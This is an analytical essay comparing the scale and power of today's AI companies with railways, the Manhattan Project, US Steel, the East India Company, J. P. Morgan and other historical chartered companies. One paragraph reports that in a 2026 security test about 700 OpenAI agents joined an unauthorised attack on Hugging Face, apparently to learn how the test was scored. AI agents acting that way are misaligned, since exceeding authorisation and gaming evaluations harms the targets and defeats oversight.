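Railway investment came in bursts, which a twenty-year average hides. Fox calculated its yearly share of GDP from a 1960 book by the economist Melville Ulmer. Fox's average for the 1870s and 1880s is 2.4 per cent, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's, but the share approached 6 per cent early in that period and fell to 0.3 per cent in the depression after the financial crisis of 1893. Van Nieuwerburgh also mentions years above 4 per cent. At its peak, railway investment was a far larger share of GDP than AI investment in 2026, and larger than the 3.1 per cent Slok forecasts for 2027.

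The railway peak is less reliable than the average. The American government did not compile national accounts until the 1930s, so economists have had to reconstruct both railway spending and GDP for the 1870s. An error in either could badly distort the figure for a single year, but would matter less in an average over two decades. Even 4 per cent would be well above what AI has reached so far.

The size of the late-1990s boom depends on which spending is counted. Slok's figure for telecoms and fibre peaks at 1.2 per cent of GDP in 2000. Fox counts all private investment in computers, other information-processing equipment and software, which reached 4.6 per cent in the same year. By Fox's measure, the dot-com boom was larger than the AI boom has been so far, although much of the spending was routine. The choice of definition also explains why Goldman's range for railways, electrification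 and the dot-com era, given as 2 to 5 per cent in eWeek's *AI Boom Barely Begun, Goldman Sachs Says*, is so much higher than Van Nieuwerburgh's averages for electrification and telecoms.

Housing investment peaked at 6.6 per cent of GDP in 2005, according to Slok, which also complicates any claim of a record for private investment in general. AI might plausibly set a narrower record, for investment in a new technology averaged over several years, but only if the projected spending happens.

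But AI investment has grown unusually fast. Slok expects data-centre spending to rise by 2.5 percentage points of GDP between 2023 and 2027, compared with 2.2 points for housing over about a decade. Vanguard, an investment company, also finds that AI investment is rising faster than investment did in most past booms, but the difference is smaller than in Slok's figures. In Vanguard's chart, AI investment gains about 1.1 points in under four years, while railways and post-war car manufacturing each gained about 1.3 points in five years.

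For the question of power, the number of people who decide where the money goes matters more than the total spent. Hundreds of companies built the American railways, and millions of households bought the houses. Five companies account for most of the AI spending, and Fox notes that none of them was among the ten biggest capital spenders in the United States a decade earlier. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, which equals about 0.7 per cent of American GDP, although some of that money goes abroad or into warehouses.

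A single private company has invested on that scale before. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, spent roughly $10 billion on construction in 1974, which was also about 0.7 per cent of that year's GDP of about $1.5 trillion. But AT&T was a regulated monopoly. Public commissions set its prices and reviewed the investments it wanted customers to pay for, whereas no regulator has that role over Amazon's data centres.

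### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

People often compare AI with two American government projects, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme. Tunguz, a technology investor, gives their peak-year costs as 0.9 per cent of GDP in 1945 and 0.7 per cent in 1966. Both figures are about twice what the budgets show.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion from 1942 to the end of 1945. It spent the most in fiscal year 1945, about $860 million, or 0.4 per cent of GDP. Tunguz gives a cost of $36 billion in 2025 prices, which equals about $2 billion in 1945 prices, so he has divided the cost of the whole project by one year's GDP. Another published figure, about 1 per cent, is the project's share of federal spending in its peak year, which is easy to mistake for a share of GDP.

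The problem with his Apollo figure is that it matches everything NASA, the American space agency, spent in 1966, about $5.9 billion. NASA's budget for Apollo itself that year was about $3 billion, again 0.4 per cent of GDP. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, also put both projects at 0.4 per cent in a 2009 comparison.

As a share of GDP, the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026 is about six times either project's peak, or more than four times by Goldman's narrower estimate. Amazon alone is spending a larger share of GDP than either project did, and at its current rate spends the inflation-adjusted cost of the entire Manhattan Project in about two months.

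But the Manhattan Project could command resources that its budget didn't reflect. The army forced residents off their land at Hanford in Washington State to make room for plutonium reactors, and the Treasury lent more than 14,000 tons of silver for electrical equipment because copper was scarce. An AI company that wants land or electricity has to find a willing seller or persuade a government to help.

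Taxpayers funded both projects, so Congress had a say over their budgets that it doesn't have over the hyperscalers'. Congress and successive presidents cut NASA's funding from the late 1960s, and the last moon landing was in 1972. But most members of Congress had voted to fund the Manhattan Project without knowing what the money was for.

The public helps pay for AI too. Van Nieuwerburgh notes in the interview that American states offer data centres tax relief and cheaper electricity, though some have begun to withdraw this support. Railways received similar help in the form of free land, and in both cases private owners kept control of what they built.

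### US Steel and the federal budget

In 1901 the banker J. P. Morgan merged Andrew Carnegie's steel company with several of its competitors to form US Steel, the first company with a capitalisation above $1 billion. Its shares and bonds had a face value of about $1.4 billion, roughly 2.7 times the $525 million the federal government spent in fiscal year 1901.

This ratio, like market value divided by GDP, compares a stock with a flow. The face value was also high relative to US Steel's physical property, which the federal Bureau of Corporations later estimated was worth about $682 million in 1901, less than half of the company's capitalisation.

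Revenue is a fairer comparison. In 1902, its first full year, US Steel reported gross sales of about $560 million, almost exactly what the federal government collected that fiscal year. The total includes sales between subsidiaries, so outside customers paid less. Even so, no company today has revenue close to the federal government's.

Nvidia is a natural modern counterpart by market value. In October 2025, it became the first company worth $5 trillion. The table also includes Anthropic, valued at the price of its share offering.

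| | US Steel | Nvidia | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | $1.4 billion (face value, 1901) | $5 trillion (October 2025) | $1.5 trillion (November 2026) |
| Value as a share of US GDP | 6% | 16% | 5% |
| Value as a multiple of yearly federal spending | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Value as a multiple of yearly federal revenue | 2.4 | just under 1 | 0.3 |
| Company revenue as a share of federal revenue | about 100% (1902) | 4% | 1% |

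Nvidia is worth more than twice as much as US Steel was relative to the economy, but about a quarter as much relative to the federal budget. The two results differ because federal spending has grown from about 2.4 per cent of GDP in 1901 to about 23 per cent now, after two world wars and the introduction of a permanent income tax, public pensions and public health insurance. A company would now have to be worth about $20 trillion to be as large relative to federal spending as US Steel was.

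If federal spending were still 2.4 per cent of GDP, as it was in Morgan's day, it would total about $770 billion in 2026, and the five hyperscalers would be investing more than that. The AI companies and their suppliers look modest next to the federal government largely because federal spending is now ten times larger relative to the economy.

That comparison somewhat exaggerates how small government used to be. In 1902, state and local governments spent nearly twice as much as the federal government, and all levels together spent about 7 per cent of GDP. They now spend more than a third, a fivefold rise rather than a tenfold one. Even with its small budget, the federal government won a court order to break up Standard Oil in 1911.

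### Personal fortunes

John D. Rockefeller, who founded Standard Oil, is the usual benchmark for private wealth. A common estimate puts his fortune at $900 million in 1913, or 2.3 per cent of that year's GDP. Another puts it at $1.4 billion when he died in 1937, or 1.5 per cent of GDP. He had given away large sums by then, and the economy had more than doubled.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared modern fortunes with Rockefeller's in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He put Rockefeller's wealth at about 2 per cent of US GDP, which would be around $600 billion today, and noted that Elon Musk already had more, at roughly $700 billion. Amodei concluded that wealth was already more concentrated than ever, even though most of AI's economic effects were still to come. He thought it plausible that AI would create personal fortunes in the trillions of dollars,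 and he worried about the political influence they would bring.

His numbers are reasonable, but they don't establish a clear record. Musk's $700 billion was about 2.3 per cent of GDP, the same as Rockefeller's share by the 1913 estimate. Most of it was stock in his own companies, and a few weeks of price changes can exceed any gap between the two fortunes relative to GDP. Private wealth is also larger relative to GDP than it was in 1913, so Musk's share of all American wealth was probably smaller than Rockefeller's.

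The growth of government affects this comparison more than the choice of estimate does. Rockefeller's fortune of $900 million in 1913 was larger than that year's federal spending of about $715 million. Musk's $700 billion would have covered federal spending for about five weeks.

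## Have private companies held the powers of a state before?

The English East India Company governed a growing part of India for about a century, collected taxes and made war. Historians call a chartered company with these powers a company-state. Rockefeller and Morgan were immensely rich, but neither could tax people or send an army against them.

### From trading posts to taxing Bengal

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. It could make laws and punish offenders as long as its laws did not contradict England's. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) traces how later charters added to these powers. At first the Company could wage war using the Crown's ships. From 1661 it could raise its own forces, appoint their officers and make peace or war with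 non-Christian rulers, and by 1677 it could mint money.

*Outsourcing Empire* (2020), by Andrew Phillips and Jason Sharman, explains why monarchs gave companies such broad powers. European rulers wanted trade and conquest in Asia but could not easily pay for either or direct them from home, since the voyage took about five months each way. A company could raise the money from investors, but it needed legal powers to protect what it built.

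In *The Company-State* (2011), Philip Stern argues that the East India Company thought and behaved like a government from the seventeenth century, disputing an older account in which its merchants became rulers almost by accident in the 1750s. In the 1680s, for example, the Company took an unlicensed trader to court and argued that it, rather than the Crown, maintained the forts and diplomacy that made trade with Asia possible. In 1689 its directors told their officials in Bombay that raising revenue mattered as much as trade, because revenue "must make us a nation in India".

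The directors had this ambition long before they could achieve it. The Mughal emperor ruled most of the subcontinent, and when the Company went to war with him in the late 1680s, it lost and had to ask for a pardon. According to the National Army Museum, the Company's armies were only a handful of guards until the 1740s, when the rivalry between Britain and France spread to India. By then the Mughal empire was breaking up.

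In 1756 the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal captured the Company's fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook the city for the Company and defeated the nawab at Plassey in June 1757. Clive had about 3,100 men and the nawab about 50,000, but much of the nawab's army never fought. Clive had secretly promised to make one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, the new nawab.

Plassey gave the Company control over the nawab, but it still had no formal right to govern. It gained that right in 1765, after a further victory, at Buxar, when the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The taxes paid for soldiers, who won more territory to tax. In 1769 Clive told Parliament that the Company had 20 million subjects, an army of 50,000 and an income of between five and six million pounds a year.

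Srivastava studied the records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. Before the conquest of Bengal, the Company usually described its powers as a privilege granted by the Crown. Afterwards it increasingly claimed them as its own right. This conclusion requires some interpretation, because the directors seldom used the word "sovereignty" and Srivastava relies largely on what they said about "rights". The directors also had a financial motive for the claim, since whoever had the right to Bengal could keep its taxes.

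Famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770. The Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda writes in *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (The Star) that the East India Company raised taxes during the famine, which killed at least one million people and perhaps as many as ten million. The range is wide partly because nobody had counted the population beforehand. The people of Bengal had no vote in the Company and no seat in the Parliament that supervised it.

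### Eighty-five years of taking the powers back

Wars, corruption and the loss of tea sales to smugglers left the Company short of money by 1772, and it asked the government for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and in return passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which put a governor-general in charge of Bengal and began regular oversight. Parliament also resolved that the Company's territory and military powers belonged to the state. But the prime minister, Lord North, did not press this claim, because the Company's monopoly was the main way Indian wealth reached Britain.

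A second act, in 1784, placed the Company under six government commissioners and forbade wars of conquest, but the Company won most of its Indian territory after that. A letter to India and its reply took ten months, long enough for officials there to start a war and agree a peace before London could object. British ministers shared the blame, because they had often helped to choose the governors-general under whom the Company expanded.

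The politician Edmund Burke instead led the impeachment of Warren Hastings, the former governor-general. The trial ran from 1788 to 1795 and ended in acquittal. Many members of Parliament stood to lose money if they voted to restrain the Company. In an August 2026 essay for the New York Times, which DT Next published in India as *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, the historian William Dalrymple says that around 40 per cent of members held its shares. Mukunda gives a lower figure for the 1770s, when nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held its stock or drew its pay.

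Parliament ended the East India Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and stopped it trading altogether in 1833. After that the Company administered its territory under government supervision, though it still had its own army. Soldiers of that army began the rebellion of 1857, and the Crown took over the Company's territory and troops the following year.

For Dalrymple, this history proves that states can control corporations if they have the courage. It is also a warning about how long that can take, since 85 years passed between the first serious act of control and the last. The outcome did little for the people the Company had governed, because the British state took over the Company's powers and kept using them.

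The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, was the model for the directors of the English East India Company. Its charter let it build forts, hire soldiers, sign treaties and wage war in the name of the Dutch Republic. In 1621 its governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, conquered the Banda Islands to secure their nutmeg, and his troops killed, enslaved or drove out most of the inhabitants. The Dutch state took over the failing company in the 1790s.

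### Popular figures about the companies

Writers who compare AI companies with the East India Company often say that it had 260,000 soldiers, twice as many as Britain. Mukunda uses this figure, while Dalrymple gives about 200,000 by 1803, also roughly twice the British total. The encyclopedia entry *Indian Army* gives the Company's armies of Bengal, Madras and Bombay a lower total of 154,500 men in 1805, up from about 18,000 in 1763. Britain was then at war with Napoleon and had around 160,000 regular soldiers, so by that count the two forces were about equal in size.

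The higher figures apply to later decades. According to Cartwright's *The Armies of the East India Company*, the Company eventually employed over 250,000 men. Nationwide Books' *John Company's Armies* puts the peak at over 300,000, but that includes regiments the Company rented from the Crown. Britain's own army shrank to around 100,000 after Napoleon's defeat. The claim that the Company's army was twice the size of Britain's is therefore roughly right for the long peace after 1815 but wrong for 1803.

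The Company did not control half of world trade. *Silicon Sovereigns* repeats the claim that it did in the early nineteenth century, when Britain as a whole had well under half. The claim may have grown out of a true statement about trade between Europe and Asia, which was a small part of world trade. Srivastava puts the English share of trade with Asia at a quarter in 1650, a third in 1780 and two-thirds in 1820. Dalrymple says that the Company carried about three-quarters of the tonnage between Europe and Asia in the 1820s.

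The Dutch East India Company's shares were worth about 78 million guilders at their peak. A guilder then bought very roughly what €10 buys now, which would make the company worth around $1 billion in today's money. Scaling its value to the size of the Dutch economy instead gives a few hundred billion dollars at most. The least plausible figure is nearly $8 trillion, since by the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, the entire world produced less than $1 trillion a year in today's prices around 1700.

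The English company's spending is a better guide to its economic importance. Dalrymple estimates that by the end of the eighteenth century it spent £8.5 million a year in Britain, about a quarter as much as the British government. The five largest hyperscalers together spend 11 per cent as much as the American government. Governments did much less then, so the company's share was easier to reach, but no AI company today comes close to it.

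### J. P. Morgan and the work of a central bank

A private actor can also take on a state's job without governing any territory. The United States had no central bank between 1836 and 1913, and J. P. Morgan twice did part of a central bank's work during that time.

In the 1890s the US Treasury promised to exchange paper dollars for gold. By early 1895 so many people had exchanged their dollars that its gold reserve was less than half of the $100 million that officials considered safe. Congress would not authorise a new loan, so J. P. Morgan went to Washington and proposed using a Civil War law that let the Treasury buy gold with bonds without new approval from Congress. He and August Belmont, who represented the Rothschild banking family, assembled a group of bankers who supplied about $65 million of gold. They agreed to bring at least half of it from Europe and to use their influence to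 stop gold flowing out of the Treasury again.

The bankers paid $104.50 for each $100 bond and resold the bonds to investors at $112.25, which caused a political scandal. The reserve recovered for some months after the rescue but then fell again, and in 1896 the Treasury sold bonds directly to the public instead.

Morgan's part in the panic of October 1907 was larger. Depositors were rushing to withdraw money from New York's trust companies, which were lightly regulated banks. The country had no central bank to lend to the sound ones and let the others fail, so Morgan sent his own men to inspect the books, refused to save one large trust and organised loans for another. When the stock exchange was about to close early for lack of credit, he raised nearly $24 million from other bankers within minutes. The Treasury helped by depositing $25 million in New York's banks. In early November Morgan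 locked the heads of the trust companies in his library until they agreed, shortly before five in the morning, to contribute $25 million to a rescue fund.

J.P. Morgan was a private banker with his own interests at stake in the Panic of 1907. During the panic, US Steel, the company he had created, bought a competitor, Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad. The purchase saved a brokerage firm that had borrowed heavily against the competitor's shares. President Theodore Roosevelt, worried about the panic, indicated that he would not oppose the deal.

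Morgan's influence depended less on his own money than on other bankers' trust in his judgement. When he died in 1913, his estate was worth about $68 million apart from his art, less than a tenth of Rockefeller's fortune. Nobody could have told from the size of his fortune that he was the man the Treasury needed. This kind of power was easier to replace than the East India Company's. Congress created the Federal Reserve six years after the panic, and Morgan's successors had no army or territory to resist it with.

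### The case for comparing AI companies with the East India Company

Dalrymple accepts that technology companies have no armies and have conquered no territory, but he argues that they are acquiring the influence of a state. He points to their lobbying, their military contracts and the American army's decision in June 2025 to commission executives from Meta, Palantir and OpenAI as reserve officers. He also compares Nvidia's market value with Germany's GDP, which repeats the mistake of confusing a stock with a flow.

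Dalrymple's essay is strongest on what happens when a company is too important for a state to let it fail. After lending the East India Company money in 1773, Parliament passed the Tea Act so that the company could sell its surplus tea in America. Protesters in Boston threw the tea into the harbour, and within three years the colonies had declared independence. Dalrymple writes as if the act alone lost Britain its colonies, although the colonists had other grievances. But Parliament did change the law to rescue a single company, and the public bore much of the cost. A government could do something similar for an AI company, even one without an army, because so many investors and lenders now depend on a few such companies.

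The political scientist Allison Stanger calls her version of the argument the "AI Raj", after the Hindi word for rule. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025) quotes her warning that democratic societies risk "permanent subordination to unelected digital sovereigns". She believes technology companies are taking over public functions in three areas, which StratNews Global's *India's Second Colonization* summarises as information, infrastructure and money. Platforms decide what people see, private satellites and cables carry people's messages, and privately issued digital currencies compete with official ones. Stanger's *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) goes further and describes a few private firms as writing the rules of a new constitution.

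In an extract on The Jackpot's *The AI Raj*, Stanger argues that a shift that took the East India Company centuries is now taking months. Her main example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led in 2025. But DOGE belonged to the American government and its authority came from the president, so it is better evidence that a company's owner can borrow a state's power than that companies are replacing the state.

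Ian Bremmer, who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, called the emerging order "technopolar" in 2021, meaning that large technology companies had joined states as geopolitical powers. He explains in GZERO Media's *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* that he never said this of oil companies or banks, because they operate in physical places that governments control. He thinks technology companies, however, are sovereign over digital space.

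Bremmer's later essay, *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, is more cautious about the companies' independence. He says export controls and the rivalry between the United States and China have forced companies to take sides. He now worries that technology companies and the American state will fuse, leaving fewer checks on both.

Bremmer and Dalrymple both rely on Musk's refusal in 2022 to extend his Starlink satellite service near Crimea, which prevented a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Two contributors to *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) write instead that he cut off access Ukraine already had. The two versions may describe different incidents, but in both, one businessman affected the course of a war. His leverage came from owning a satellite network that Ukraine could not replace, and had little to do with AI. AI models could give their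 owners the same leverage if governments came to depend on one supplier. *The Invisible Charter* argues that many countries are already adopting models that they cannot audit, replicate or refuse.

### Why the comparison is limited

A royal charter let the East India Company judge and punish people, and a Mughal grant let it tax them. No government has given an AI company similar powers. Atal and colleagues describe a 2021 proposal by Nevada's governor to let a technology company that bought 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion set up a local government with its own taxes and courts. The public objected, and he soon dropped the proposal.

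The Company also drew strength from distance. Parliament could summon its directors in London, but its army was five months away by sea. American AI companies have their offices, executives and many of their data centres in the United States, within easy reach of its courts and police. This weakens Bremmer's claim about digital space, because AI depends on data centres that need land and electricity. Economic Security Project's *In the Media* reports that local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026.

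A government with this kind of access can act quickly. In 2020, Jack Ma criticised China's financial regulators. Days later, the authorities halted his company Ant Group's share sale, two days before trading was due to begin. Investors had expected the sale to value Ant at more than $310 billion. American officials face more legal obstacles, but they also have many ways to hurt a company that depends on them for contracts and permits.

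Companies also tend to lose their position faster than states do. In his contribution to *Oligarchic sovereignty*, Daniel Drezner notes that none of the ten largest companies by market value in 1980 was still in the top ten in 2025, while eight of the ten largest economies were. The East India Company lasted 274 years, but for much of that time a royal monopoly kept English competitors out. No AI company has such a monopoly.

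This is more reassuring for Americans than for anyone else. Parliament always had some authority over the East India Company, but the people of Bengal had none. Other countries now run important services on American companies' computers. Sarah Logan, writing in the same forum, reports that three American companies have 63 per cent of the world's cloud computing market and that Indonesia has moved its immigration service to Amazon's cloud. Indonesia can regulate Amazon's local business or change suppliers, options Bengal's taxpayers never had, but it cannot summon Amazon's directors as the American Congress can.

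Founders of technology companies may also have more control over their companies than the East India Company's leaders had over theirs. The East India Company's directors answered to shareholders at quarterly meetings. Mark Zuckerberg holds over 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, according to *Concentration of Power in the Broligarch Era* (Michelotti, 2025), so the other shareholders cannot remove him. But he still needs thousands of employees to carry out his decisions.

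### Power without people's cooperation

Hadshar argues that AI may eventually weaken that last restraint. Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, made a similar argument about states in a September 2026 essay, which he said reflected only his own views. Rulers have had to bargain with soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers because all of them could refuse to cooperate. If autonomous weapons did the work of soldiers, AI systems replaced officials and data centres produced most of the state's income, rulers would no longer need that cooperation. Citizens might still vote, but they would have little bargaining power.

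His argument may matter even more for companies. A company that wanted to use force today would have to recruit thousands of people willing to break the law for it. Enough autonomous machines would remove that need, but the company would still need weapons, somewhere to make them, and a way to avoid being stopped by a government with an army.

The East India Company's history supports the idea that power depends on cooperation. The nawab lost at Plassey because his commanders withheld their cooperation. In 1766 many of the Company's European officers in Bengal resigned together over a pay cut, and Clive relied on Indian soldiers to restore order. *The Company's Sword* (2022) describes how white officers used their position to claim influence over colonial policy. The Company lost India after its own troops rebelled. Many soldiers in the Bengal army were high-caste Hindus from the same region,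 and the *Indian Army* entry suggests that the resulting solidarity helps explain their central part in the revolt.

But the same history suggests that the restraint was weaker than Ball implies. Indian soldiers fought for the Company for a century before the rebellion, and many stayed loyal during it. When they refused, it was often over their own pay, religion or conditions of service. They did not mutiny to stop the Company taxing Bengal during the famine, and the starving had no urgently needed labour to withhold. Because a ruler needs only enough people to cooperate, this check often failed those who most needed it. It was still a real check, and automation would remove it.

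Current technology is a long way from what Ball describes. Income and payroll taxes still provide most of the American government's revenue, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined sales equal only about 2 per cent of that revenue. No army could yet occupy a city with machines alone. Drones have changed the war in Ukraine, but people still build, supply and repair them, and both sides still need many soldiers to hold ground.

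Government administration is closer, because so much of it already runs on computers. Alina Utrata, another contributor to *Oligarchic sovereignty*, describes how DOGE's small team demanded access to federal agencies' systems in early 2025 and put employees on leave if they refused. According to court documents, members of the team could read and alter the code behind Treasury payments. DOGE needed only passwords and the president's support to get this access, not advanced AI. Utrata argues that such control lets a few people stop spending without persuading Congress or the officials who would normally carry out the decision.

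AI systems are also not yet reliable enough to replace obedient staff. Ball mentions the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack during a security test, although nobody had authorised it. Anyone who relied on such agents to enforce their orders would be taking a serious risk. But METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. They were not refusing an order because they thought it was wrong, as a soldier might.

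## What happened when earlier companies of this kind had rivals?

A chartered company's monopoly bound only the subjects of the ruler who granted it. The English East India Company could ask the Crown to keep other English merchants out of Asia, but the Dutch and French ignored its charter, and the Crown sometimes licensed English competitors. The American railways and oil refiners of the nineteenth century had no legal monopoly and at first faced far more competitors.

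### The Dutch merger of 1602

The first Dutch fleet to reach Java came home in August 1597. Within three weeks the States General, the assembly that governed the Dutch Republic, received eight requests to make similar voyages, according to van Veen's *Decay or defeat* (2000). Merchants in several cities set up their own companies, which together sent 66 ships to Asia between 1595 and 1601, according to *An Admiralty for Asia* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2010).

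The companies bid against one another for pepper in Java and then competed to sell it in Europe. According to UMass Dartmouth (2017), this drastically reduced Dutch profits, but the merchants were far from ruin. Gelderblom and colleagues calculate that people who invested in every Amsterdam voyage earned an average of 27 per cent a year. Few Amsterdam pepper prices survive from the late 1590s, so historians cannot measure how much customers gained.

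Some merchants merged their companies voluntarily. In 1598 eight companies that traded between Amsterdam and Africa merged, and one of their directors told a shareholder they had done so to avoid competition. Companies trading with Asia merged in Zeeland in 1600 and in Amsterdam in 1601. Johan van Oldenbarnevelt, the Dutch Republic's leading politician, had been pressing for a single national company since 1597. He thought the rivalry weakened the republic in its war against Spain, whose king also ruled Portugal and its Asian trading posts.

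World History Encyclopedia's *Dutch East India Company* calls the company's founding "essentially a state-imposed merger", which is a little too strong. Pieter van Dam, the company's own lawyer, wrote in the 1690s in his *Description of the Founding of the V.O.C., the Dutch East India Company* that the union took "much argument and persuasion". The directors of the old companies helped draft the charter and kept their positions for life. In return for merging, they got a 21-year monopoly. Anyone else who sailed from the republic past the Cape of Good Hope would lose their ships and cargo, according to Reynders and Gerritsen's *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company* (2009).

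The merged company was more warlike than the companies it replaced. In 1603 the States General told it to send fewer but larger ships, with enough men and guns to harm the enemy. A few important directors and investors objected and left. Three directors of an earlier company had refused to join the merged one. In 1608 they stated before a notary that the early companies had never sent soldiers to conquer Spanish or Portuguese property, and had refused official requests to do so in 1601.

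The new company's spending supports what these men said, although they were trying to win an argument. *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2012) describes how the company spent money on soldiers, forts and a permanent Asian fleet, which left some of its branches short of cash. Van Veen reports that it had seven forts and 600 soldiers in Asia by 1610. Coen conquered the Banda Islands in 1621. The separate companies had also clashed with people in Java, but probably none of them could have paid for a war of conquest.

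### Two English East India companies

*Securing the East India Monopoly* (Bogart, 2014) finds that English and Scottish authorities licensed rivals to the East India Company in 9 per cent of the years between 1600 and 1701. This competition sometimes harmed people in Asia. One rival, the Courteen Association, seized several Indian ships on its first voyage in 1635. Indian governments blamed the East India Company, took its goods and imprisoned its agents.

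The most serious challenge came when King William III needed money after years of war with France. The Company offered to lend him £500,000 at 4 per cent interest. A rival group of merchants offered £2 million at 8 per cent, and in 1698 Parliament gave them the monopoly, though the Company could keep trading until 1701. The larger loan cost the government £160,000 a year in interest, eight times as much as the Company's would have.

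Much of the contest took place in Westminster. Witnesses told Parliament that the Company had spent £200,000 or more on gifts and bribes in the early 1690s. Its assets exceeded its debts by £2.4 million in 1685 and £1.2 million in 1695. By 1703 it owed about £400,000 more than it owned. Bogart attributes much of this decline to the campaign against the rivals, although the Company also lost ships in the war. He gives no prices for Indian cloth or pepper that would show whether customers gained.

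The old company's allies, the Tories, did well in the elections of 1701, and the two companies agreed to merge the following year. They completed the merger in 1709, after lending the government another £1.2 million without interest. By law, Parliament could now end their monopoly only after repaying everything it owed them, a total of £3.2 million. In 1730 merchants from London, Bristol and Liverpool offered to refinance the debt and open the trade to anyone who paid a fee, but the House of Commons rejected the offer by 223 votes to 138.

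Between 1702 and 1760 no new rival won permission to trade. Bogart, who studies property rights, sees this as a sign of growing security. It also meant that the company that conquered Bengal in the 1750s and 1760s had no English competitor and was hard for Parliament to replace.

### The British and French in India

France had its own East India company, whose Indian headquarters was at Pondicherry on the south-east coast. In the 1740s its governor there, Joseph-François Dupleix, began lending trained troops to claimants to Indian thrones in exchange for land and money. The British company soon did the same. When two men claimed the Carnatic, the region around both companies' main southern ports, the French backed Chanda Sahib and the British backed Muhammad Ali.

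The competition gave Indian rulers a choice of ally, but it also did them great harm. Chanda Sahib lost the war, and his enemies beheaded him in 1752. Muhammad Ali kept his throne but spent the rest of his life deep in debt to the British company and its employees. The British company took over the government of his state in 1801. The two companies had also fought for years on land where other people lived and farmed.

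Indian rulers had fewer possible allies once the British had defeated the French. The British captured Pondicherry in January 1761. The peace treaty of 1763 returned it, but the French company never recovered its military power, and the French king suspended its monopoly in 1769. Indian rulers could still hire French officers. The nizam, or ruler, of Hyderabad had about 14,000 men under French command until 1798, when the British made him disband them. Tipu Sultan of Mysore sent ambassadors to Paris to ask for an alliance, but no French army came to his aid, and he died fighting the British in 1799.

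### The fur trade in Canada

The Hudson's Bay Company received its English charter in 1670 and competed with French traders for about a century. When the French moved into its territory in the late 1730s, the Company raised the price it paid for furs, which directly benefited the Indigenous people who trapped and sold them. After Britain conquered New France in 1763, Scottish merchants in Montreal took over the French trade, as AM Digital's *The Economic History of the Fur Trade, 1670-1870* recounts. Several of them formed the North West Company.

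For some years the two companies competed fairly peacefully. Carlos argues in *The Causes and Origins of the North American Fur Trade Rivalry* (1981) that the Napoleonic Wars changed this by reducing demand for furs and causing a financial crisis at the Hudson's Bay Company in 1809 and 1810. The company responded by competing much more aggressively.

Lord Selkirk, one of the Hudson's Bay Company's main shareholders, founded a farming colony on the Red River, across the North West Company's supply routes. In 1814 the colony's governor banned the export of pemmican, the preserved meat that fed the North West Company's canoe crews. On 19 June 1816 his successor, Robert Semple, confronted a party of Métis, people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, at Seven Oaks, in what is now Winnipeg. The Métis were allied with the North West Company. Semple, 20 of his men and one of the Métis died in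 the fight that followed. Two months later Selkirk used hired former soldiers to seize the North West Company's main depot. The nearest courts were hundreds of miles away, and years of lawsuits settled little.

The British government wanted the violence to stop and pressed the companies to merge, which they did in 1821. Parliament allowed the government to grant them a monopoly that reached well beyond the Hudson's Bay Company's original territory. Carlos and Hoffman (1986), in *The North American Fur Trade*, conclude that the merger gave the companies the highest joint profit available. By then, however, overhunting during their long bargaining had used up much of the potential gain.

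Each company had a reason to take beaver before the other could. After 1821 the merged company tried to conserve them where it had no competitors. But in the Oregon Country, where American trappers were approaching, it trapped out whole valleys to keep them away. The merger was therefore good for the beaver in most places, but many Indigenous trappers lost their second buyer.

### American railways and oil refiners

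A railway has to pay for its track whether its trains are full or empty, so competing lines in the United States often cut their rates until none of them could cover its costs. They then formed pools, which were agreements to divide the traffic or the revenue. The economist Robert Porter studied a pool among railways that carried grain from Chicago to the east coast between 1880 and 1886. He estimated in 1983 that rates were about two-thirds higher when the agreement held than during price wars.

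Competition helped some customers much more than others. A merchant in Chicago could choose between several railways, while a farmer in a small town often had only one, and might pay more to send grain a short distance than the merchant paid to send it much further. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned pools and secret discounts, restricted higher charges for shorter journeys and created a federal commission to enforce these rules. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that the commission could not set rates, and Congress did not give it that power until 1906. Meanwhile the railways replaced their pools with mergers and shared ownership. By 1906 seven groups of investors controlled about two-thirds of the country's track.

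Railway workers gained little from the competition. In 1877 the largest eastern railways ended a rate war and cut wages by 10 per cent. About 100 people died in the strikes and riots that followed. Accidents killed nearly 2,000 workers in the year to June 1889 and injured about 20,000, many while joining wagons by hand. Automatic couplers already existed, but a railway that fitted them saw little benefit while other companies' wagons still had the old kind. Congress made automatic couplers compulsory in 1893.

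Standard Oil absorbed most of its rivals in oil refining and, according to Montague, controlled 95 per cent of the American oil business by 1878. Accounts differ on how it did this. Macmillan's *John D. Rockefeller, Standard Oil, and the Trust* gives the traditional account, in which secret railway rebates let Rockefeller sell below his competitors' costs until they failed. McGee (1958) found "little or no evidence" for such predatory pricing, and argued that it was usually cheaper to buy a competitor than to ruin it. The two accounts are partly compatible, because rebates made competitors more willing to sell. In early 1872, Standard Oil bought 22 of the 26 competing refineries in Cleveland within a few weeks.

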